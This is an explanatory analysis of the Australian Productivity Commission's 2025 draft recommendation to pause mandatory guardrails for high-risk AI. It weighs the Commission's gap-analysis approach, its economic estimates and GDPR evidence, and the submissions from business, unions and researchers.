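# The Australian Productivity Commission's 2025 call to pause mandatory AI guardrails

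## What did the Productivity Commission ask the government to pause?

On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian Government, recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The industry department had proposed the guardrails eleven months earlier. They were ten duties, such as testing and risk management, for organisations that build or use AI where it could do serious harm. The Commission wanted the government to first check how far existing law dealt with those harms, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

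The Commission advises the government on economic, social and environmental policy, drawing on inquiries and public submissions. An Act of Parliament underpins its independence, but it cannot make rules, and the government can ignore its advice. Its advice on AI came from one of five inquiries into Australia's weak productivity growth. Treasurer Jim Chalmers ordered all five on 13 December 2024 and announced them in the Treasury's *New PC inquiries on the five pillars of productivity* (2024). Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson led the inquiry on data and digital technology, and in August 2025 published its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

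An interim report is a draft for comment. Chalmers had asked for preliminary recommendations by the middle of 2025 and final ones within twelve months of his request, so the Commission labelled everything it proposed in August a "draft recommendation", and anyone who disagreed had until 15 September to say so. The government did not have to respond at that stage. The draft still had some weight because it came from the government's own economic adviser, which was publicly telling a government department to stop.

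AI was one of four subjects in the report, along with data access, privacy law and digital financial reporting. In the AI chapter, the Commission also raised the separate and more disputed question of whether copyright law should let developers copy protected works to train their models without the owners' permission, but it only sought views on this.

### The ten guardrails

The proposal dates from 5 September 2024, when the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released it for consultation in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Earlier that year, after a round of submissions, the government had concluded that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm in high-risk settings. It also wanted low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather, to continue largely undisturbed. The department therefore proposed preventive duties that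 would apply before a system reached the public. They would fall on developers, who design, build, train or adapt AI models, and on deployers, who use an AI system to provide a product or service. Ordinary users would have no new obligations.

In plain words, an organisation with a high-risk system would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with clear roles, staff training and a plan for complying with the law.
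2. Look for risks, reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use.
3. Secure the system and keep control of its data, including the data's quality, origin and legality.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in.
6. Tell people when AI plays a part in a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI, and make its best effort to mark AI-generated content.
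7. Give people a way to complain about the system or contest its results.
8. Share information about data, models and risks with the other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the guardrails, before putting it on the market and at intervals after that.

Developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, would also have to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

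A voluntary version of the list already existed. As the law firm Corrs noted in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*, the government released the proposals and a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. The standard, in the words of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, "does not create new legal duties". Its first nine items closely match the mandatory set, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*, and the difference lies in the tenth. Where the mandatory list had the conformity assessment, the voluntary one asked organisations to engage with the people their systems affect. (In October 2025 the department published simpler guidance, with six practices, to update the standard.)

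The Commission mentioned this difference in a footnote and called it slight, but it seems larger than that, because a conformity assessment requires a company to demonstrate that it has met the other nine guardrails before it can sell its product. The burden would depend on who did the assessment. The department had left that open, and the assessor could be the developer itself, an outside firm or a public authority.

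### What would count as high risk

For systems whose uses are known or foreseeable, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed a set of principles in place of a fixed list. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar importance to them
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
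- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Not every use of a sensitive technology would be high-risk either, and the department gave the example of unlocking one's own phone by face recognition. The department asked whether a list of high-risk uses, modelled on the approach of the European Union and Canada, would give businesses more certainty.

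The department wanted to treat general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as high-risk by default, without waiting for a particular use, because nobody can foresee every use of a model that writes text, produces computer code and answers medical questions. It was less clear about which models it meant. Its section on definitions limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but eleven pages later it wrote that the government "proposes to apply mandatory guardrails to all GPAI models". It also asked the public whether to cover all of them, and whether to set a threshold based on technical capability, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training.

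The Productivity Commission read the proposal as applying to models above some threshold, and warned that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok might exceed it. The department's broader wording would cover all three whatever the threshold, along with many weaker models, so the Commission, if anything, understated the reach of the proposal it objected to.

### Three routes into law

The department set out three ways of making the guardrails binding, listed the strengths and weaknesses of each, and asked the public which would work best. It had not settled on an Australian AI Act.

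One option was to work through existing laws, sector by sector. Agencies would review each relevant law and add whichever guardrails it lacked, and the existing regulators would enforce them. Businesses would deal with rules and officials they already knew. But the department expected regulators to adopt the guardrails in different ways and at different speeds, and the duties could apply to developers only where the existing law already allowed such rules.

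Another option was framework legislation, a single statute that would define high risk and the guardrails for the whole economy. Its provisions would take effect only as Parliament or regulators changed other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would again be responsible for enforcement. This would fix the inconsistent definitions, but the limits on the regulators' powers would remain.

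Only the last option was a full AI Act, with duties that applied directly and an independent regulator to enforce them, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department thought this would give the most consistent coverage and would reach developers. It also saw a risk of duplicate obligations, and suggested exempting sectors that their own laws already regulated adequately, such as medical devices.

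One of the three routes, the department's sector-by-sector approach, would have begun with a review of existing law, as the Commission's plan would. Under that route, each agency would have looked for places where its law fell short of the ten guardrails. The Commission wanted agencies to start from a use of AI and the harm it might add, and to leave open whether the law needed anything new.

In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its October 2024 submission to the department's consultation, the Productivity Commission ruled out an AI Act, saw advantages in the sector-by-sector approach and was willing to consider framework legislation if that proved more consistent and easier to amend. Ten months later, in its interim report, the Commission went further and asked the government to pause steps to mandate the guardrails, with no exemption for either approach it had been open to.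 It said the guardrails could require changes to existing regulation or a new economy-wide law, and did not distinguish between the two in asking for the pause.

### The three draft recommendations

In draft recommendation 1.1, the Productivity Commission asked the government to complete, publish and act on the reviews already under way, which it calls gap analyses, "as soon as possible", and to begin the missing ones "immediately". Each review should consider how people use AI, how much risk of harm AI adds in a specific use compared with the status quo, and whether existing rules cover that risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement. If they do not, the review should work out how to change them. Any regulatory response should be proportionate, based on risk and outcomes-based, which means that it sets the result to achieve or avoid and leaves the method to the business. It should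 also be technology-neutral "where possible", which means that it targets a harm whatever tool causes it.

Under draft recommendation 1.2, "AI-specific regulation should be a last resort", the government should consider such regulation only for uses of AI that meet both of these criteria: "where existing regulatory frameworks cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle the issue" and "where technology-neutral regulations are not feasible".

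The Commission applies the same test to the department's proposal in draft recommendation 1.3, under the title "Pause steps to implement mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI". It asks the government to stop moving towards mandatory guardrails until the reviews are complete, and to only ever apply them to harms that existing frameworks cannot mitigate and for which new technology-neutral regulation is not possible. The second request, which the title omits, would outlast the pause. It is arguably the larger change, because the department had designed the guardrails as a common baseline for all high-risk AI.

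The recommendations set an order for the government's options. It would first review existing law and adapt it where it fell short. If that was not enough, it would try a new law aimed at the specific harm, and only after that would it regulate AI itself. The Commission's example of a law aimed at a harm is the criminal offence that Parliament passed in 2024 in response to sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). The offence covers sharing any sexual image of a person without consent, real or fake, so a court does not need to determine whether AI produced it. *Making the most of the AI opportunity*, the Commission's set of research papers from January 2024, had argued for much the same order.

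Some of the public language was blunter than the recommendations. On the release page for the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), King said that economy-wide rules targeting AI "could see Australia fall behind the curve". In the report, the commissioners accepted the practices that the guardrails describe. They called them "reasonable risk-management practices for many organisations", said the voluntary version was especially useful to smaller businesses without their own procedures, and noted that many larger companies already did something similar. They objected to making the guardrails mandatory across the economy, mainly because this would duplicate existing rules. They also wanted the government to say openly that AI-specific regulation remained an option for the future.

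The length of the pause is unclear because the Commission described its end in two ways. Under draft recommendation 1.3, the government could resume once the reviews were complete. In the surrounding chapter, the Commission wrote that the pause should last until the government had also acted on them, which could take far longer if Parliament had to amend several laws. The Commission set no deadline and did not fully list the reviews that had to finish. Of the four publicly announced federal reviews it named, two had reported by August 2025, both on health. The other two, on consumer law and copyright, were either unfinished or unpublished. The Commission also knew of agency reviews that the government had not yet announced.

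## Why did the Commission want existing law reviewed first, and does the argument hold?

The argument starts from the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fake images, manipulation of public opinion and copyright infringement all existed before AI. In its interim report, the Productivity Commission argued that AI mainly lets people cause such harms more cheaply and on a much larger scale. Regulators should therefore address the risk that AI adds, starting with the laws that already cover the older form of the harm.

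The Commission then sorted high-risk uses of AI into three types:

- uses that existing law can control, perhaps after some changes, such as those that raise privacy issues
- uses that call for a new law, but a technology-neutral one, such as sexually explicit deepfakes
- uses that only AI-specific rules can control.

The Commission gave no examples of the last type because it expected gap analyses to find them. The mandatory guardrails would apply to all three types. The Commission reasoned that where existing or technology-neutral law was enough, businesses would have to comply with two sets of rules to achieve one outcome. Nobody can sort the uses into types without examining the law, so the review had to come before the guardrails.

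In its final report of December 2025, the Productivity Commission explained more fully why it preferred technology-neutral law. A general ban on discriminating against job applicants still applies when employers replace today's AI with something else. If the ban covered only discrimination using AI, employers could still discriminate without it, and firms would have a reason to avoid AI even where the old method is just as harmful.

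The Commission's argument is hard to dispute for the harms it discussed at any length, but less convincing for some that it only listed. One of these is loss of control over AI systems, which appears in a list the Commission took from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI. The Commission did not say what older risk loss of control extends, or which existing law would deal with it.

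### How a gap analysis works

The Commission wanted each field reviewed by the agency that already knows it. The agency would ask the basic questions in draft recommendation 1.1, which are what risk AI adds and whether existing rules cover it. It would also ask who can influence the risk, whether AI makes the law harder to enforce, and whether a rule written for human workers still applies once a machine does the job. If only a new law could fix the problem, that law would have to bring a net benefit and add as little as possible to what major economies already require.

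In the final report, the Productivity Commission described four kinds of gap that agencies might find:

| Kind of gap | Example | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common | Sexually explicit deepfakes | A new technology-neutral law or an extension of an existing one |
| The law covers the harm but may not apply when someone uses AI | Unclear meaning of "manufacturer" in consumer and medical device law | An amendment to make clear that the law applies |
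| The law applies, but AI makes breaches much more likely | Fraud | Stronger enforcement or higher penalties |
| The law applies, but AI makes it hard to establish who is liable | A "black box" system whose part in causing the harm is difficult to prove | No single remedy; it depends on the circumstances |

The Commission treated AI-specific law as a fallback for every kind of gap except the second. The method seems sensible, but the task is enormous. The Commission expected the reviews to cover most areas of civil and criminal law and wanted the government to complete them urgently.

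### Medical devices

The Commission's best evidence of duplication came from medical devices, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that the agency's legislation was "largely appropriate" for the growing use of AI. It also compared the TGA's rules with the ten guardrails and, according to the Commission, found close parallels to all of them. A company that sells an AI medical device legally would therefore probably meet the guardrails' aims already. If the guardrails became mandatory, it would have to prove compliance twice, with no gain in safety.

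This is a fair objection to a badly designed AI Act, but a weaker one to the proposal as a whole, because the industry department had already suggested exempting medical devices from such an Act. The department's sector-by-sector option might also have added nothing to the TGA's rules.

The TGA also found more problems than the Commission's summary suggests. The Commission reported that the framework was robust and that some definitions might need to change. But the TGA had also described a compliance problem with digital scribes, which are AI tools that turn a consultation into clinical notes. Developers say scribes are not medical devices because they only summarise. Users told the TGA that scribes often propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician has not mentioned, which would make them medical devices that need approval before sale. The TGA wrote that scribes are "potentially being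 supplied in breach of the Act".

So the law covered the risk, but clinics were using unassessed software anyway. The guardrails might not have helped, since a developer that overlooks one law may overlook another. Guidance and enforcement were missing, and the Commission includes both among its remedies. The TGA has since published guidance on when its rules apply to such software and made software medical devices one of its 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027, as the law firm Clayton Utz noted in *Healthcare software*.

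### Sexual deepfakes

The Commission's model of a new technology-neutral law is the 2024 offence of sharing sexual images without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Sexual deepfakes were difficult and expensive to make until AI made them cheap, and they spread online.

Parliament created the offence before any of the four federal reviews the Commission named had reported. The pause would not have prevented a similar law, because it applied only to economy-wide rules for AI. To that extent the example supports the Commission. But the offence applies only after somebody has shared an image. It does not require developers of image generators to test whether their products make such images, or to reduce the risk that they will. The guardrails were meant to create duties of that sort, so a country might reasonably want both the guardrails and the offence.

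### General-purpose AI

The Commission also objected to treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. Its own method assesses the risk of each use separately, so a chatbot rewriting an email and the same chatbot advising on a dose of medicine would be different cases, possibly covered by different laws. The department's approach would place duties on the model before anyone had assessed either use. Most commercial chatbots could be classed as high-risk, even if existing law controlled their uses well.

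The Productivity Commission made a technical mistake in explaining how a capability threshold might work. A footnote in the interim report defines FLOPS as the number of calculations a system can perform in a second, which measures computing speed. The thresholds the department had mentioned, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, are for the total number of operations used to train a model. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵. Hardware ten times as fast would take less than 12 days, but the threshold would treat the two resulting models alike because training them took the same amount of computation.

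The mistake does not invalidate the objection, because popular chatbots could exceed either kind of threshold. But it obscures the purpose of a training threshold, which is to indicate roughly what a model may be able to do before anyone knows all its uses. In its final report, the Commission repeated the objection but left out the footnote.

*Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), from the nonprofit research group Gradient Institute, challenged the use-by-use method itself. The institute observed that the principles behind the recommendations would stay the same if "AI" were replaced with a new form of transport. It thought those principles sound for a technology with fixed capabilities that scientists understand well. But it argued that the most advanced AI is different, because its capabilities change unpredictably, people use it in ways nobody anticipated,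 and even its developers understand little of its inner workings. A review of today's uses could soon be out of date, and the regulator might not be able to judge the risk even for those uses.

The Gradient Institute wanted a national body to study advanced AI and advise the government. It did not conclude that Australia needed broad mandatory rules immediately. In its final report, the Productivity Commission said that agencies should work with the government's new AI Safety Institute, which partly meets the Gradient Institute's proposal. But the problem with use-by-use review remains. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it is unclear which sector's regulator would run the gap analysis, and the developer is probably best placed to test for the danger before release.

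### Process and outcomes

In the final report, the Commission added that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and risk management, and so do not directly prevent harm. A business could complete all the required steps and still release a harmful product. Under an outcomes-based law, the business would be responsible for that harm.

This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's praise for the medical device framework. If the ten guardrails have close parallels in that framework, then it regulates processes too. It also generally requires a device to be assessed before it goes on the market, and the Commission did not suggest replacing it. The Commission also gave cars as an example of where technology-neutral law may not be enough, since each model must meet national design rules before anyone can import it.

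Preventive rules make most sense where the harm is severe or where it is hard to prove afterwards who caused it. Some uses of AI fit that description, but many do not. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose carefully where the guardrails apply, but it gives little reason to think they would not work.

### What would protect people during the pause?

The main flaw in the argument is that the Productivity Commission counted some risks as already controllable when Parliament had yet to pass the laws needed to control them. The Commission wrote in its interim report that the first two types of high-risk use "can already, by definition, be dealt with adequately by other regulatory mechanisms". But the first type included risks that existing law could control only after an amendment, and the second consisted of risks that needed a new law. Privacy was the Commission's own example of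 the first type, and it thought that privacy law needed changing.

The guardrails would have duplicated other rules only where adequate rules were already in force. Elsewhere, they might have served as a stopgap or covered risks that the reviewers missed.

On the other hand, the pause would not have removed any existing protection, because the guardrails were still only a proposal. Existing law would continue to apply, and the government could strengthen it in the meantime. The drawback was a delay to rules that might or might not have worked, and its seriousness depended largely on how long the pause lasted.

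The medical device review shows why it matters whether the pause would end when the reviews were finished or only once the government had acted on them. The TGA carried out its review in 2024 and reported in July 2025, so if finishing was enough, this review was already complete when the Commission published. But many of its findings call for further review, and the TGA planned more consultations during 2025 and 2026. If the government also had to act on the findings, the agency that the Commission held up as a model could have delayed the guardrails for another year or more. The Commission could have answered much of this criticism by setting a deadline.

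### The submissions for and against

Participants in the inquiry broadly agreed that the government should look for gaps in existing law. They disagreed about whether the guardrails should wait.

Business groups generally favoured delaying mandatory guardrails. In its final report, the Productivity Commission listed the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia and the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) among the supporters of delay, along with companies such as Amazon and Wesfarmers. The AIIA had told the inquiry that it supported using existing frameworks, and that any new laws should focus on high-risk uses until the development of AI was clearer. The bank Westpac had said in 2024 that financial firms already face extensive regulation, much of which applies when they use AI.

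If the guardrails came before the review, a firm in that position might set up tests and records to satisfy them, then have to redo the work when its own regulator amended the sector's rules. Where the two sets of rules overlapped, it might need a court to decide what it had to do. If the review came first, the existing rules would still protect the firm's customers in the meantime, so they would lose little by waiting.

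The argument is weaker in sectors with lighter regulation, and business opinion varied. ADMA (2025), a marketing industry body, warned that heavy-handed or vague rules could impose unnecessary costs, especially on smaller businesses. ITS Australia (2025), which represents the transport technology sector, welcomed outcomes-based regulation but wrote that the pause "carries risks".

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney offered the most developed alternative. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, agreed that technology-neutral law should be the default. But they called a comprehensive review of Australian law a "Herculean task" and thought it unnecessary. They proposed a quick review of the areas where AI poses the greatest risk, alongside work on the guardrails. Framework legislation would then provide default definitions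 and duties, which other laws could depart from. Under that legislation, whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI would be presumed legally liable for its effects unless they showed otherwise. They argued that waiting for a comprehensive review would prolong uncertainty for business and could leave the government to legislate in haste after a crisis.

Davis and colleagues also criticised the Commission for estimating the economic gain from AI, at A$116 billion over a decade, without estimating the cost of the harms. As an example of those harms, they gave additional scam losses of about A$500 million a year. That figure is rough, because they extended a rise of just over 25% in the first four months of 2025 to a full year and attributed it to AI. Fraud is already illegal, and criminals would be unlikely to comply with the guardrails, so the example is more relevant to enforcement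 than to the pause.

The Commission replied that the reviews had to come first because, even if the two processes ran in parallel, officials would have designed the guardrails without the reviews' results and could not have made clear how the guardrails fitted with other laws. The medical device review weakens this reply because it suggests that the two processes did not have to run in isolation. The TGA opened its public consultation a week after the department published the guardrails, held two joint webinars with the department, and compared its own law with the proposed list. The Commission's main evidence of duplication exists only because the department had already drafted the guardrails when the TGA did its review.

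ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, argued that Australia needs an overarching AI law to make its existing laws work, because AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that any existing law is extremely difficult to apply to them. Researchers linked to the centre also considered part of the search for gaps redundant. In *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, Sheard, Suzor and colleagues wrote that the Commission had disregarded many recent findings by regulators, government departments and law reform bodies.

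The Commission accepted that AI can make liability harder to establish and that the guardrails might solve some of those problems. But it argued that they would be unnecessary where liability was clear and insufficient in some other cases, so it wanted the gap analyses to show where they would help. This is a reasonable answer on liability, but it does not address the complaint that many gaps were already known, in which case a pause to look for them would gain little.

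Other critics worried about speed. The Commission listed the policy group Good Ancestors and several trade unions among the opponents of delay, many of whom said AI was developing so fast that the community needed dedicated legislation. Good Ancestors had earlier warned the inquiry that AI could make terrorist attacks easier. Some critics also doubted the benefits the Commission expected. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), the media union MEAA questioned whether higher productivity still leads to higher wages, and Digital Rights Watch (2025) complained of a "rose-tinted view". On speed, the Commission answered that applying existing law properly was itself urgent and that AI-specific law could follow where necessary. This answer is less reassuring because the Commission set no timetable.

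Two of the unions, the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the United Workers Union, also disputed that existing law was adequate for AI at work. The Fair Work Act requires enterprise agreements to provide for consultation with employees about major workplace changes. The unions said this was insufficient for AI, but employer groups disagreed. The Commission cited the requirement in its interim report when it discussed workers' concerns. In its final report, it also recorded the disagreement but did not settle it. An agency reviewing the law would have to decide how much say workers should have, which is as much a political question as a legal one.

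The objection from the Law Council of Australia (2025), which represents the legal profession, is harder to dismiss because the Council agreed with much of the Commission's case. It supported the gap analyses and the last-resort rule, and it opposed a comprehensive AI Act. But its position on the pause was "Do not support", and it wanted work on the guardrails to continue as a priority because of the pace of technological change. These views are consistent, since two of the department's three legal routes did not involve an AI Act. The Commission listed the Law Council among participants with "reservations" about the pause, which understates its opposition. The Commission's general reply was that gap analyses must come before AI-specific rules, but it did not explain why work on adding the guardrails to existing laws had to stop as well.

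## What evidence did the Commission have that regulation would do harm, and what did it take from Europe?

The case for the pause also depended on what regulation would do to the economy, because duplicated rules matter only if complying with them is costly. The Commission warned that "poorly designed regulation could stifle the adoption and development of AI". It supported the warning with an estimate of what AI is worth, studies of a European privacy law, complaints from businesses and a comparison of AI laws abroad. It cited no study of the economic effects of an AI law. Such laws were too new for such a study. In August 2025, the European Union (EU) had not yet applied the duties for high-risk systems in its AI Act.

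### The A$116 billion estimate

In its interim report, the Productivity Commission collected forecasts of how much AI would raise multifactor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital). The forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 13% over a decade. The Commission thought gains above 2.3% were likely, though with "considerable uncertainty".

The Commission reached 2.3% by changing two assumptions in the lowest forecast, which came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Both calculations use Hulten's theorem, under which the gain for the whole economy equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the gain within that share.

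| Step | Acemoglu | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 70% |
| Share of economic activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in multifactor productivity | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated the share of tasks a single firm could profitably automate at 2022 computing prices. The Commission replied that computing costs are falling fast and that firms can buy ready-made tools instead of building their own. It assumed that half of adoption would be custom systems, profitable for 50% of the exposed tasks, and half would be ready-made ones, profitable for 90%, which gives an average of 70%.

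Both calculations of the gain per task start from labour savings of 21.5%. Acemoglu counted only the labour savings and, because labour accounts for a little over half of output, got 11.5%. The Commission thought AI would often save capital too, since eight programmers who do the work of ten also need fewer laptops and less office space. It assumed that AI saves both in half of cases and only labour in the other half, which gives 16.4%.

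The Commission then divided 2.3% by labour's 53% share of income to get a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. If employment and working hours stayed the same, GDP would rise by the same percentage. Australia's GDP was A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3% of that is about A$116 billion.

The Commission described this as extra GDP "over the next decade", and Davis and colleagues took it to be a ten-year total. But the arithmetic implies a larger benefit, with annual GDP about A$116 billion higher once the whole productivity gain had arrived. The Commission used the same method for its data reforms, converting a 0.5% productivity gain into A$13 billion "annually".

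The 50–50 splits are guesses, and they affect the estimate. If AI saved only labour, the gain would be about 1.6%. But the estimate could easily be too low, because most of the evidence on individual tasks comes from early AI models, and AI has improved greatly since. In its final report, the Productivity Commission added that even a 0.5% gain would be worth about A$26 billion.

The Commission's A$116 billion figure estimates what AI might add to the economy. The calculation does not model regulation, so it gives no indication of what the guardrails would cost. The Commission acknowledged that it had "not been able to directly estimate" the effect of AI reforms and offered the figure as a benchmark. SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'* reported that the Commission had estimated AI could add this amount "only if the government avoids stifling the technology with heavy-handed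 regulation", a condition that does not appear in the modelling.

Regulation could change the formula's result by changing the adoption rate. If compliance costs cut the share of profitable tasks from 70% to 60%, the gain would fall to about A$99 billion. But the Commission did not estimate such a drop, and the guardrails would apply only to high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The guardrails might even raise adoption in some fields, since the Commission wrote that consistent and reliable regulation can promote trust and make businesses more willing to invest.

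The Commission estimated that complying with privacy law costs large Australian firms about A$2 billion a year. It multiplied its estimate of how many of these firms hold personal information by compliance costs from an international survey. The method was crude. The survey's respondents came from firms unusually active in privacy, so the Commission divided their costs by five, a choice it called "somewhat arbitrary". It made no similar estimate for the guardrails, which is partly understandable because the industry department had not settled which systems they would cover or who would assess them. Even so, a rough range for the guardrails' costs would have been more useful than the A$116 billion figure.

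Davis and colleagues suggested estimating the missing cost of AI's harms by combining the adoption rate of AI in important decisions, how often the systems fail and how much each failure costs. They cited Robodebt, an automated government scheme that did not use AI, as an example of how expensive failure can be. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years but ended up paying A$2.4 billion to the people affected. Whether the pause was worthwhile in economic terms depends on the compliance costs it avoided and the harms it allowed, and the Commission did not have a figure for either.

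### Europe's privacy law

The Commission's best evidence that regulation can damage an economy concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Among other things, the GDPR sets strict rules for consent, gives people a right to have their data erased and allows large fines. The interim report cited these studies of its effects:

- Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that firms in Europe reduced their data storage by 26% relative to the United States.
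- Jia and colleagues (2021), also using the United States as the comparison, found that venture investment in technology fell by 24%.
- Koski and Valmari (2020) found that the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points, again relative to the United States.
- Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law halved the entry of new apps into the global market.
- Goldberg and colleagues (2024) compared e-commerce before and after the law and found a decline.
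- Blind and colleagues (2023) found that firms shifted from radical innovations towards incremental ones.

The Commission also cited a survey in which firms with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million on the transition, and another in which smaller firms bore a proportionally higher burden.

Comparing Europe with the United States helps to separate the effect of the GDPR from worldwide trends, but the comparison is imperfect, as the Commission admitted in a note. Many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR, so the studies may understate some effects. Changes in market concentration may explain other effects, though not the overall results. Most of the evidence is also short-term, and the damage may have faded as firms adapted.

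The studies make it hard to accept the claim by Davis and colleagues that there is "little, if any, evidence" that privacy laws stifle innovation. Their other objection, that the Commission ignored the harms the GDPR probably prevented, is stronger. A privacy law is partly meant to make firms keep less personal data, so a 26% fall in storage may be as much a sign of success as a harm. The fall in venture investment and the missing apps are more worrying, but how much consumers lost depends on what the apps would have done with their data.

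This evidence is of doubtful relevance to AI guardrails. The GDPR applies to ordinary businesses that handle personal data, whether or not they do anything dangerous with it, and it restricts the use of data that many of them need to operate. The guardrails would mostly require testing, documentation and oversight, and would not apply to low-risk uses. Firms in the EU consistently rated the right to erasure as the hardest GDPR obligation to implement, and the guardrails contain no similar requirement.

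Some of the lessons probably carry over. Testing and record-keeping have fixed costs, which are harder for a small developer to cover than a large one. Requiring a conformity assessment before release could also discourage new products, much as the GDPR seems to have discouraged new apps. The GDPR would be a closer comparison if the government treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, because the duties would then affect tools that businesses use for ordinary work. The GDPR is a reasonable warning about broad, expensive compliance rules, but nobody can use the 24% or 50% figures to predict the effect of the guardrails.

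The Commission relied on the comparison more heavily as the inquiry went on. In the interim report, the GDPR studies appeared in the privacy chapter, where they are most relevant, and the AI chapter only referred to them. In the final report, the Commission moved them into the AI chapter, with the same numbers and caveats.

### Does the threat of regulation deter investment?

The Commission argued that regulation can do harm before it exists, because a firm may put off investing if it fears that future rules will make a technology unprofitable or cannot tell what the rules will be. Three businesses or business groups had told the inquiry something similar.

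The Australian Information Industry Association complained of a "wait-and-see" effect and a "dampening effect on investment", which it blamed on uncertainty about unfinished legislation. The accounting software company MYOB was also uneasy about developing AI under unclear rules, but it asked the government to clarify the guardrails' status and timing, the definition of high risk, and who in the supply chain would be legally responsible. Montu, a healthcare company, said that unclear rules had caused "hesitancy in adoption". It mainly feared regulatory overreach, but it also said that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

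These complaints are about uncertainty. The government could reduce it by either passing the guardrails or dropping them, but a pause with no end date does neither. The Commission answered that new rules would also be uncertain until courts had tested them. It wanted the government to express a strong preference for technology-neutral law, so that businesses could largely rule out costly economy-wide regulation. That would help, but businesses would still have to guess what the gap analyses would find and whether the government would use its last resort.

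Economic research supports the general point about uncertainty. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, reviewed studies that linked policy uncertainty to lower investment and employment, especially in sectors that depend heavily on government decisions. Investment in AI is often hard to reverse because a firm has to retrain staff and redesign its work as well as buy software, so it can be worth waiting to see what the rules will be.

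Brennan and colleagues, like the Commission, favoured technology-neutral law. They thought detailed AI-specific rules could become inflexible and burdensome as the technology changed. But they also wrote that a lack of regulatory direction adds to the uncertainty, and warned that if the national government deliberately did very little, the states might pass a patchwork of their own laws. Their work supports choosing a clear policy and keeping to it rather than leaving the question open.

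The Commission conceded in its interim report that it was "difficult to know" how far such concerns had reduced investment. If they had, Australia might be slower than similar countries to take up AI, but the data it collected were mixed:

- Australia had the 15th-highest number of visits to ChatGPT in March 2024, and ranked in the top ten per person.
- In a survey of 21 countries, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, against an average of 48%.
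- In a survey of employees and students in 13 Asian and Pacific countries, Australians used AI less than the regional average.
- Demand for workers with AI skills, as measured by job advertisements, grew 36% more slowly in Australia than the global benchmark.

By December, the Commission had reached the firmer view that individual Australians used AI about as much as people in similar countries, but that businesses were lagging. In early 2025, 33% of firms with fewer than five employees had adopted AI, compared with 82% of those with 200 to 500.

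This pattern does not show that the guardrails proposal was to blame. The Commission suggested that Australia's generally low rate of business investment might partly explain the pattern, and called the link with policy settings uncertain. Some of the data also predate the proposal. The ChatGPT figures, for example, come from six months before the department published it. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare investment before and after September 2024, or compare firms that expected to face the guardrails with firms that did not, and the Commission cited no study that did either.

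### The EU AI Act and the "regulation taker"

The Commission's main example of AI-specific law was the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans some uses and sets different obligations for the rest, with new bodies to enforce them. In its interim report, the Commission saw few signs that the rest of the world would follow. Japan had passed a law with minimal duties and no penalties, and a Canadian bill had stalled in parliament.

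The Commission wanted Australia to be a "regulation taker", a country that fits its rules to those of larger economies. Australia imports much of its AI, and most Australian developers want to sell abroad, so unusual local requirements could keep products out of the country or make exporters comply with two sets of rules. The Commission had already argued in its 2024 research papers that international approaches would partly determine Australia's own.

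This is a good argument against rules unique to Australia, but the guardrails were not especially distinctive. The Commission itself noted that the voluntary version drew on an international standard for managing AI and on the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If a developer already had to meet similar requirements in Europe, meeting them in Australia might cost it little. Australia would gain something by adopting such rules, because a foreign law gives Australians no rights. Davis and colleagues argued that, with the United States and the EU taking different paths, Australians cannot assume that protections imposed elsewhere will benefit them.

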